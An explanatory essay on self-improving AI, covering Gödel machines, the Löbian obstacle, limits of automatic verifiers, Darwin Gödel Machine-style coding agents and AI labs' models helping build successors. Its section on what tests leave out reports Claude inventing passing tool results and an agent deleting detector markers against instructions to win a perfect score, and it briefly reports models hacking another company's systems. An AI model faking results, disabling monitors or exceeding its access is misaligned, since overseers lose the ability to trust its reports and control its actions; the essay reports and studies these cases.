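The machine can contain a full description of its own software for the same reason a quine can. It can simulate itself but doesn't have to. Schmidhuber notes that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does.

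Some target theorems should be easy to prove. If a rewrite takes a second and doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher for years, the machine can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without calculating the exact utility with or without it. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a 100-year life that spends ten years building itself faster hardware. Another machine, in a world where the best policy is to press the same lever forever, deletes its proof searcher because it no longer needs it. A Gödel machine can change its goal, but only if the change is better according to the current goal.

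### In what sense it is optimal

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal". The target theorem compares rewriting now with continuing to search, which includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later.

Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours left and earns 1 point per hour. Rewrite A would raise the rate to 2 points per hour. If the machine keeps searching for 100 hours, it will find rewrite B, which would raise the rate to 3. If A deletes the proof searcher, adopting it is worth 2,000 points and waiting for B is worth 100 + 2,700 = 2,800, so the target theorem is false. If A keeps the proof searcher, the machine can adopt A now and B later, for 200 + 2,700 = 2,900 points. The theorem is then true, and the machine adopts A if it finds a proof.

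This guarantee amounts to little more than the target theorem itself, and it is relative to the axioms, goal and proof searcher that the designers supplied. The machine won't make an excellent rewrite if it can't prove that the rewrite is excellent. Schmidhuber also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but they need to be true, since consistent axioms can have false consequences. A machine with false axioms about its environment could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

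Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, mainly because the proofs are so hard to find. Schmidhuber's search is optimal in the sense that it takes at most a constant factor longer than the best proof-writing program would take alone. But if that program consists of 100 instructions chosen from 16 possible ones, the factor is about 16^100, or 10^120. The machine could speed up its search by rewriting it, but it would first have to use the slow version to find a proof that justifies the rewrite.

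The axioms are another difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that a real agent is part of its environment, so its model of the environment has to fit inside that environment. Any practical set of axioms must therefore leave out a great deal, and the machine can prove fewer rewrites useful when its axioms describe less of the world.

Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful. But people often adopt improvements without proof. An engineer who finds that a new algorithm does better on 90 of 100 varied problems has good evidence for using it. Zhang and colleagues observe that builders of practical self-improving systems have likewise replaced proof with testing.

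### Vinge's principle

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge found that he couldn't work out what characters much more intelligent than himself would do. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to explain why this is difficult. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play chess as well as it did. More generally, according to Vinge's principle, a designer who could predict a successor's every move would already be as capable as the successor.

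Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* raises the objection that someone could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second, so a person who took one second per position would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. That person would also be playing as well as Deep Blue. The principle applies only to exact predictions made in time to be useful. Anyone could predict that Deep Blue would probably win, or that it would deliver checkmate if it could do so in one move.

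LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* explains that Deep Blue's programmers didn't know what moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible games, which justified their belief that it would play to win and play well. Similarly, when you decide to think about a problem for another minute, you can't know what you will think, but you expect your thoughts to be aimed at solving it.

A machine that designs a successor has to judge it in the same way. It can try to prove a general statement, such as "every action the successor takes is safe", since it can't list the successor's future actions and show that each one is safe. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares studied how to make such reasoning reliable when the successors are far more intelligent than the reasoner. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California.

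### Löb's theorem

Suppose a machine operates a nuclear reactor and acts only when it can prove from a set of axioms T that the action is safe. It considers handing over to a faster successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. The successor will do only what T proves safe. To approve the handover, the machine must therefore prove from T that any action T proves safe is in fact safe, and in general it can't.

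The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for the statement "T proves P". If T is strong enough to reason about arithmetic and about its own proofs, then:

if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

In other words, T can show that a proof of P would be reliable only if T can prove P anyway. The theorem's own proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, much like the programs in Kleene's theorem:

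1. Let L be the sentence "If T proves L, then P". In symbols, L is equivalent to □L → P.
2. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves □L → P, because that is what L says. T also proves □L, because it can check its own proof of L. Together these give a proof of P.
3. T can follow the reasoning in step 2, so T proves □L → □P.
4. By assumption, T proves □P → P. Combined with step 3, this means that T proves □L → P.
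5. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore also proves □L.
6. From □L and □L → P, T proves P.

Let P be "action b is safe". If the machine could prove, for every action b, that a proof of safety in T is reliable, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that every action is safe, including switching off the reactor's cooling pumps. So if T is sound, the machine can't prove that safety proofs in T are reliable for every action. It could check the proof for any particular action, but by Vinge's principle it doesn't know in advance which actions the successor will take. This is called the Löbian obstacle.

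A machine can avoid this problem if its axioms are stronger than its successor's. Let T₁ consist of T and the assumption that everything T proves is true. A machine that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T, but that successor can't approve another one like itself. Adding ten such assumptions, each about the theory before it, gives T₁₀. Designers who started with T₁₀ could get ten successors, each of which might be faster than the machine before it but would have weaker axioms and could prove less.

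The obstacle may also affect the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber says that a proof of the target theorem automatically shows that the rewrite is good for all the later rewrites it affects. That is correct if the machine finds such a proof. But when the rewritten machine will keep changing itself based on its own proofs, the first machine may have to show that those proofs are reliable, because finding proofs faster doesn't help if their conclusions are false.

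### Ways round the obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff introduced the obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it can approve a successor with the same essential properties, which can then approve another, and so on. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* defines trust between logical agents as the ability to prove that a successor's conclusions will be true.

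One proposal, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same axioms. It adds a symbol k, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and a new axiom: if T proves a statement about k, and k is greater than 0, then the statement is true of k − 1. This is weaker than assuming that everything T proves is true, and induction on k shows that it is safe. When k is 0, the new axiom claims nothing. If the axioms are true for some value of k, everything they prove about that value is true, which is what the new axiom claims when k is one larger. However, a machine can prove only that its descendants will be safe for the next k steps.

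Giving an agent more trust in its successors can cause a different problem, called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button but can do it on any day. Each day it may wait if it can prove that the button will still get pressed. It reasons that tomorrow's version will follow the same rule and so will also make sure the button gets pressed. If the agent trusts this conclusion, it waits. Every later version does the same, so the button never gets pressed.

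*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of requiring certainty. Armstrong didn't show that such agents tile, but the paper sketches some basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a method a reasoner can use to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements. For example, before anyone has calculated the 10^100th digit of pi, it seems reasonable to give a 10% chance that it is 7. The method treats probabilities as prices in a betting market, where a bet that costs 10 cents pays a dollar if the statement is true. It sets the prices so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

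As a result, the reasoner comes to trust its own later beliefs. If it learned only that its later self would give some statement a probability of at least 90%, it would now give the statement at least about 90%. It doesn't have to prove that its later self will be right, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this trust. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, with no specified time limit, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The guarantee also covers only the reasoner's beliefs about mathematics, not the actions of a successor.

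Some critics doubt that the obstacle matters in practice. Engineers routinely prove facts about real programs, even though no method works for every program. People also rely on their own future judgement without any proof that it is sound. Defenders reply that a system might change itself a billion times. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of doing harm, about a thousand would be harmful, so ordinary confidence wouldn't be enough.

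Both points seem right to me, but the obstacle applies only when a machine has to justify its own standard of proof. Designers can avoid that requirement by choosing the axioms themselves and putting a fixed proof checker between the machine and its actions. The machine could then improve everything except the checker.

### No verifier accepts exactly the improvements

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that no automatic verifier, whether or not it relies on proof, can accept every improvement and nothing else.

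Their verifier receives the current program p and a candidate q, and must always finish with a decision to accept or reject q. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise, including when it runs forever. The candidate q is an improvement if it scores higher than p.

Let p be a program that outputs 0, so it scores 0. By Kleene's theorem there is a candidate q that contradicts the verifier, just as the program D contradicted its predictor. If the verifier accepts q, q outputs 0 and is no better than p. If the verifier rejects q, q outputs 1 and is an improvement.

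The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some behaviours score higher than others. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result is close to a restatement of a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice showed that no procedure can always finish and correctly tell whether a program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For a fixed p, being better than p is a property of this kind.

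They also show that no verifier can, in general, pick out an improvement from a list that contains one, even if it doesn't have to judge every candidate and can read the program that generates the list. The list can consist of copies of p and one candidate that outputs 0 if the verifier picks it and 1 if it doesn't.

Random choices don't help either. If a verifier tosses coins and is wrong at most a third of the time, a slower program can try every possible sequence of tosses and give the more likely answer. That program would always be right, which the theorem rules out. Keeping the verifier's code secret makes the troublesome candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists.

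Moser and colleagues exempt verifiers that consult a person, because they don't count a person as a procedure that always finishes. This exemption comes from their definitions, not from evidence that people judge better. If a computer could reproduce the person's decisions, the proof would apply to these verifiers too.

### Bounded tests and falling quality

The guarantee returns if the verifier evaluates only what candidates do within T steps. It runs each candidate for up to T steps and picks one that scores higher than the current program within that limit. With 1,000 candidates and T set to a million, this takes about a billion simulated steps. To contradict the verifier, a candidate would have to run this whole procedure within its own million steps, so it would run out of time and score 0. The number of candidates and the time for generating them must also have limits.

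However, the verifier's decisions are now correct only about the bounded score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this score rises every time while the true score falls. With ten tasks, it works like this:

| Updates accepted | Tasks solved within the time limit | Tasks solved eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
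| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The first program solves all ten tasks, but too slowly to score. Each update lets the program solve one task quickly but makes it unable to solve another. The verifier accepts the update because it never detected the slow solution that was lost.

None of these programs contradicts the verifier or refers to itself, so this problem is different from the one in the impossibility proof. A test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, and Moser and colleagues recommend running one occasionally. The decline in this example also has to stop, because any program that solves a task within the time limit also solves it eventually, so the true score can't drop below the time-limited score. If a test differs from the real goal in some other way, the true score may have no such lower limit.

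### Why improvement is still possible

The impossibility theorem shows that no verifier can be right about every possible program, but a verifier can still avoid ever accepting a bad change. The simplest way is to reject every change. The Gödel machine uses a more useful rule, accepting a change only if there is a proof that the change is an improvement.

Such a verifier always misses infinitely many improvements. A proof that q is better than p has to show that p never outputs 1, which may mean showing that p runs forever. If every true case had a proof, a program could search for one while running p, and either the search or the run would eventually give an answer. This would settle, for every program, whether it ever outputs 1, which Turing's work on the halting problem shows to be impossible.

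A Gödel machine can miss infinitely many improvements and still have infinitely many left to find, and programmers can choose designs that are easy to reason about. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in program verification and language models makes it worth reconsidering systems that must supply a proof with each change to themselves. An unreliable language model could write the proofs, because a small program can check them, and checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

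A verifier can also be useful without guaranteeing that each change is an improvement. During training, AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far. A new network that was no better would have passed by luck about 2% of the time, and one that was slightly better would usually have failed. The test was still good enough for AlphaGo Zero to become superhuman at Go.

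## Coding agents that test modified versions of themselves

In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), software creates new minds from seeds, strings of code that describe fifteen million small interacting programs. The software can rarely predict what an untried mutation to a seed will do. Usually the only reliable method is to run every computation the altered seed would run, which Egan calls no different from "growing the seed, creating the mind, predicting nothing".

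People have quoted this passage in debates about whether a mind can understand itself. It also suggests a way to manage without that understanding, which is to grow the seed and see what the mutation does.

Researchers have since built programs that improve themselves this way. Most are coding agents, which combine a language model with ordinary software that lets the model read, write and run code. The agent's own software is also code, so the agent can change a copy of it and run the copy on test problems, without having to predict how the copy will do or prove anything about it.

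### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Gödel machine ignores any improvement that it can't prove. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, considered such proofs impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system, so they used test results instead. Their system keeps a growing archive of coding agents. The first is a simple one, built around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each round goes as follows:

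1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that have high scores and few working children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written like a feature request to a programmer.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the most promising agents then attempt another 140.
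5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

In the first step, an agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is its number of working children. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After nine children its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only 20%. The system therefore keeps returning to weaker agents that it has hardly explored. This turned out to be useful, because the ancestors of the best agent in one run included two that had scored lower than their own parents.

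The changes were ordinary software engineering. One let the editing tool show selected lines and replace a single passage. Another made the agent try again if its solution was empty or altered only the test files. Later changes had the agent produce several solutions and use a model to choose the best.

### Scores, comparisons and transfer

Zhang, Hu and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problem reports from Python projects, with hidden tests that check whether the agent has fixed the problem. Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in six languages. The table shows the best agent's results after 80 rounds, for the full system and for versions with parts removed.

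| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the same SWE-bench tasks, OpenHands, a leading open-source agent that people had designed around the same model, scored 51.0%.

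The archive made the biggest difference. Without it, the system had to build on its latest version, so one bad change made every later improvement harder.

Self-modification mattered less. When the starting agent made every change, so the search for better agents never itself improved, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, nearly two-thirds of the full system's 30-point gain. That version cost about $10,000, while the full run took two weeks and cost $22,000. With equal budgets, the difference in scores might have been smaller.

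The scores in the table also overstate the best agents' performance, because the same tasks were used to guide the search. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested the best Polyglot agent on the whole benchmark, it scored 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent, a gain of about 17 points instead of the table's 24.

Many of the improvements also worked with other models, benchmarks and programming languages. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% and the starting agent 19.0%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 33.0% and 23.0%. The same agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used to develop it. In another run, an agent developed only on Python exercises also did well in other languages.

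The agent developed on Polyglot transferred less well. It had used o3-mini for its test tasks, and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet it scored 33.3%, only slightly above the starting agent's 32.0%. Some of its changes presumably made up for weaknesses that Claude didn't have.

SWE-bench has since proved less reliable than it seemed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a version that people had screened to remove unsolvable tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems from this version that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

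These flaws make the scores harder to interpret, but they probably don't explain the rise from 20% to 50%, because the starting agent and its descendants used the same model and faced the same tests. The agents could also have overfit, since o1 saw the hidden tests for a failed task when it proposed a change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no sign that agents had stored answers to particular tests, and the transfer to Polyglot supports that finding.

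### What the systems may change and what judges them

The Darwin Gödel Machine could change only the software around its language model. The model's weights, the coding tests, the instructions to o1, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping children stayed fixed. Other systems differ in how many of these parts they can change.

An early example was STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts with a short program called an improver, which prompts a language model for better versions of any program it receives and returns the highest-scoring one. The researchers then gave the improver its own code to improve, and scored each new improver by how good other programs became after it had worked on them. With GPT-4 the improvers got better over several rounds, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 they got worse.

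Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, changed how the search chooses parents. They found a mismatch between how well an agent codes and how well its descendants perform, so their system pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose each agent attempts 100 tasks. Agent A solves 50 and its two children solve 30 and 20, while agent B solves 40 and its two children solve 50 and 60. The pooled success rates are 33% for A's family and 50% for B's, so the system will usually extend B's family.

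*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the procedure for proposing changes editable too. Each agent contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the judges change too. For instance, a code reviewer develops alongside the programmer whose work it grades. To prevent the two from simply coming to agree, the system keeps each judge fixed for a period, then replaces it only if a challenger does better on a separate set of examples with known answers, such as code changes that people accepted or rejected. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old judge.

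| System | What may change | What judges a change |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver program | The scores of programs it has improved |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Coding tests |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Coding tests, pooled over descendants |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and the procedure for changing it | Fixed tasks in several fields |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | All of these and the judges | Fixed tests, and judges that must pass a fixed test |

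Two other systems change different parts of the process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), Dream-RSI builds simulations from records of its past searches and uses them to improve how it explores, but leaves its coding agent unchanged. Dream-RSI comes the closest of any of these systems to partial self-simulation.

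None of the systems in the table retrains its language model, which limits what they can gain. Iacob and colleagues ran their search with GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a set of long engineering tasks. At low reasoning effort, the agent they found solved 82.1% of the test tasks, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from a search with fixed judges and 68.8% for the model in a minimal agent. At high effort the minimal agent solved 83.0%, so the search had helped about as much as letting the unchanged model think for longer. The new agent solved 85.7% at high effort, which cut its lead over the minimal agent from 13.3 points to 2.7.

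### Whether the improver got better

A rising score doesn't show that a system is getting better at improving itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that the Darwin Gödel Machine does get better at this as it gets better at coding, because changing its own code is a coding task. Some evidence supports them, since about 51% of the new agents the full system produced could still edit code, compared with 33% when the starting agent made every change. But the mismatch Wang and colleagues found means coding scores are an imperfect guide to an agent's ability to improve itself. The argument also wouldn't apply to an agent that writes poetry, because writing better poems doesn't help it edit its code.

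A clearer test is to freeze an improver, give it a new kind of task, and measure how much better its products become. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues first developed agents on two tasks, predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then froze the meta agents and gave them 50 attempts to produce a good grader of Olympiad-level mathematics. The table shows the median gain over five runs, on a scale where 1 means agreeing with the human experts every time.

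| What the researchers carried over | Gain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| The task agent only | 0.10 |
| The meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, so the improver had itself improved. It had added a memory of earlier attempts and a record of which changes had helped. The researchers had also adapted a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine by hand to the first two tasks, but its agents gained nothing on the third.

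However, the graders began at zero because they answered in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. The head start also had little effect in the long run. When the meta agents could keep changing themselves for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, which is not a statistically significant difference. A human-designed grader scored 0.67.

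This experiment compares an improver before and after development on other tasks. Recursive self-improvement would require the gains to continue from one generation of improvers to the next. To test for this, researchers could take improvers from rounds 0, 20, 40 and 60 of a run and give each the same language model, starting agent, budget and unfamiliar task. If each later improver produced larger gains, the process would be recursive. If the gains levelled off after round 20, the system would have found a few useful methods and then stopped getting better at improving agents.

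Zhang, Zhao and colleagues don't claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang place virtually all current systems at the second of Yampolskiy's three levels, where software improves within a fixed method. The *Hyperagents* experiment is evidence of a step beyond that level, though the rules for selecting and testing agents remained fixed.

### Why a test avoids the limits on self-prediction

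A reasoner can't always predict its own behaviour before it acts, and it can't hold a complete copy of its current state in its own memory. Neither limit affects an agent (the parent) that tests a modified version of itself (the child). The child is a separate program with its own memory, it can run on another computer, and the parent can wait for it to finish. Programs that do the opposite of what someone predicts aren't a problem either, because the parent runs the child instead of predicting what it will do.

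The search doesn't require a complete understanding of each child, but some understanding makes it much more efficient. Random edits to a Python program usually break it, while about half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's children worked, because a model with considerable programming knowledge generated each change. The model's predictions were unreliable, but they only had to be good enough to choose which children to build.

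### What testing costs

Each modified agent has to be tested separately. Zhang, Hu and colleagues estimated that running an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350, or nearly $6 per task. Luck has a large effect on a score from so few tasks. If an agent solves half of all such problems, its score on a sample of 60 has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points.

Small improvements are therefore expensive to detect. Suppose a change would raise an agent's success rate from 50% to 52%. If the two versions attempt separate samples of n tasks, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.5/n). For the 2-point gain to equal two standard errors, n must be about 5,000, ten times the size of SWE-bench Verified. Testing each version would cost about $29,000, more than the whole two-week run cost. Giving both versions the same tasks would reduce the number needed somewhat, but a system that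 improves in many small steps would still have trouble identifying which changes had helped.

Some changes also take a long time to show their value. A better way of organising a large program might help only after months of further work on it. A one-hour test would miss the benefit, however many times the system repeated it.

### What tests leave out

A search keeps whatever scores well, including changes that help only on the test. Moser and colleagues used constructed programs to prove that bounded scores can rise while true performance falls. Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw something similar in a real system.

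Researchers noticed that, instead of running a program's tests, Claude sometimes wrote out a fake tool call and an invented result in which every test had passed. They used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix this. Their detector relied on special markers that the agent's software wrote whenever Claude really used a tool. If the markers appeared in Claude's own text, Claude was imitating a tool call.

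One agent got a perfect score after only two changes. It had removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector could find nothing even though Claude could still invent results. Another agent partly solved the actual problem and scored 1.67 out of 2, but a search based only on scores would have ranked the cheating agent higher. The agents couldn't see the detector's code while making their changes. When they could, this kind of cheating was more common.

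The researchers caught the cheat by reading what the agent had changed, which is practical for a few agents but not for thousands. The Red Queen Gödel Machine is designed to improve the judge automatically. In one experiment, Iacob and colleagues found that an AI reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. They then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting the AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and still agreed with the real acceptance decisions 80% of the time.

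It is less clear that better judges led to better work. Iacob and colleagues also developed an agent that writes mathematical proofs. When the panel of graders included one that had developed alongside the agent, the agent scored 4.33 out of 7 and a system designed by people scored 4.07. Without that grader, the agent scored 4.03 and the other system 4.08.

The paper-writing agents had a similar problem. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the best agent's papers, compared with 21.8% for an agent from a search with fixed judges. But one reviewer accepted 86% of the best agent's papers and another accepted only 5%. No human reviewed the papers, so it is unclear whether the agent learned to write better papers or only to please AI reviewers.

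## AI laboratories whose models help build the next models

None of the coding agents in those experiments retrained the language model it ran on. AI laboratories regularly train new models, and their existing models now write much of the code for the next ones.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that researchers, AI agents, automated tests and computers can together form the loop of recursive self-improvement, as long as the improvements from one cycle help to produce the next. A single AI doesn't have to rewrite itself. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic uses the term more strictly, to mean a model that builds its successor fully autonomously, which the company says no model does yet.

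### Predicting a model before training it

A large training run can take months and cost over $100 million, so a laboratory wants to know in advance how good the model will be. Simulating the run step by step would mean doing the training itself, so researchers train much smaller versions and use a formula called a scaling law to predict the full model's performance. These trials and other experiments use most of a laboratory's research computing power. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

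The best-known scaling law comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained over 400 models in 2022. The models had between 70 million and about 16 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens of training text, and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The constant 1.69 is their estimate of the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable.

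The table applies the formula to a small trial model and to two large models from DeepMind.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial model | 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.58 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 |

The small model takes about 1/5,000 of the compute that Chinchilla does. Gopher and Chinchilla take roughly the same amount, but the formula predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla. For Gopher, the size term adds only 0.05 to the loss and the data term adds 0.25, so it had plenty of parameters and too little text. DeepMind trained Chinchilla to test this conclusion. On an exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5% and Gopher scored 60%.

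The scaling law predicts a model's performance from two numbers, without representing what the model knows or how it reasons, so it is a successful example of modelling only the critical aspects of a system. It also fits Vinge's principle, since the designers know roughly how well the successor will predict text but not what it will write. But researchers use the trial models to predict the successor's performance, not to simulate the people or models doing the research, so nothing in the process simulates itself.

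### Where scaling laws have failed

Chinchilla also corrected an earlier law, published in 2020 by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. The earlier law implied that a laboratory with ten times as much compute should make its model about 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about 3.2 times. They attributed the difference to a training setting that Kaplan's team hadn't adjusted to the length of each run. For about two years, laboratories had been building models that were too large for the amount of text they used.

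The new law had errors too. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI reconstructed its data and found that the published constants fitted the data poorly. Their corrected version predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher. Chinchilla's predicted loss is still lower, but by about half the margin that the published constants gave.

Even an accurate prediction of the loss may reveal little about a particular ability. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most 1/10,000 of its compute. But one test involved judging whether a gamble that turned out badly had been sensible, and earlier models had done worse on it as they grew. Extending that trend would have predicted a still lower score for GPT-4, which instead got almost every question right.

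Small trials can also make an idea look less useful than it is. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others, who estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year in small models and 2.5 a year in the largest. Over three years, those rates compound to factors of about 3 and 16. A laboratory that judged every idea on small models could therefore reject some of the ideas that would help large models most, and so could AI agents that run thousands of small experiments.

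### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Google's Gemini models to improve computer programs. The models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become starting points for more changes. The coding agents that rewrite their own code use a similar method, but some of the programs AlphaEvolve improved help to train Gemini itself.

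AlphaEvolve made one of the programs used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The program multiplies large matrices, which is much of what a neural network does. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

A 23% gain turned into 1% because of Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a task takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes

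1/((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. The figures for Gemini imply that this program took up about 5% of training time. Even if it had become infinitely fast, training would have been only about 5% faster.

AlphaEvolve is a case of a model speeding up the training of its successors, and the tests used to judge its changes were reliable. But training a model 1% faster doesn't necessarily make it better at finding the next improvement. Google DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said each cycle of improvement took months.

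### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale behind this figure, which Epoch AI developed:

- AL0 means that AI plays no part in the work.
- At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction.
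- At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution without any human involvement.

By August, over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic calculated these figures itself from internal records such as Slack messages, using its own models to rate the work. The index measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how much progress results. If the work Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, Amdahl's law implies that research would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The actual speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to supervise the work Claude leads.

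In October 2025, OpenAI set goals of building an AI system that works at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that, in an update on this work in early September 2026, OpenAI also said it had paused some training after its models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

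Tests of how well AI does research by itself have had mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. They also cite Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra's 2026 study of four attempts at autonomous research, which found weaknesses in judging what was worth trying and in carrying it out.

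Anthropic has some evidence that its models' judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues describe a comparison in which Claude and human researchers made decisions about AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But choosing a good next step is easier than planning and completing a whole project.

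### Whether research has become faster

By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each merging about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Research did not become eight times as fast, because someone has to check the code and many experiments have to wait for computers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

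Staff at AI laboratories report large productivity gains from AI, but their estimates are unreliable. Anthropic's employees estimated in spring 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) warns that it is difficult to get accurate answers to such surveys. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, had seen this problem in a 2025 experiment, in which it randomly decided whether experienced programmers could use AI for each task. The programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. AI tools have improved greatly since then, though people may be no better at judging their effect.

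Anthropic was more cautious than its staff in its risk report of August 2026. The company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

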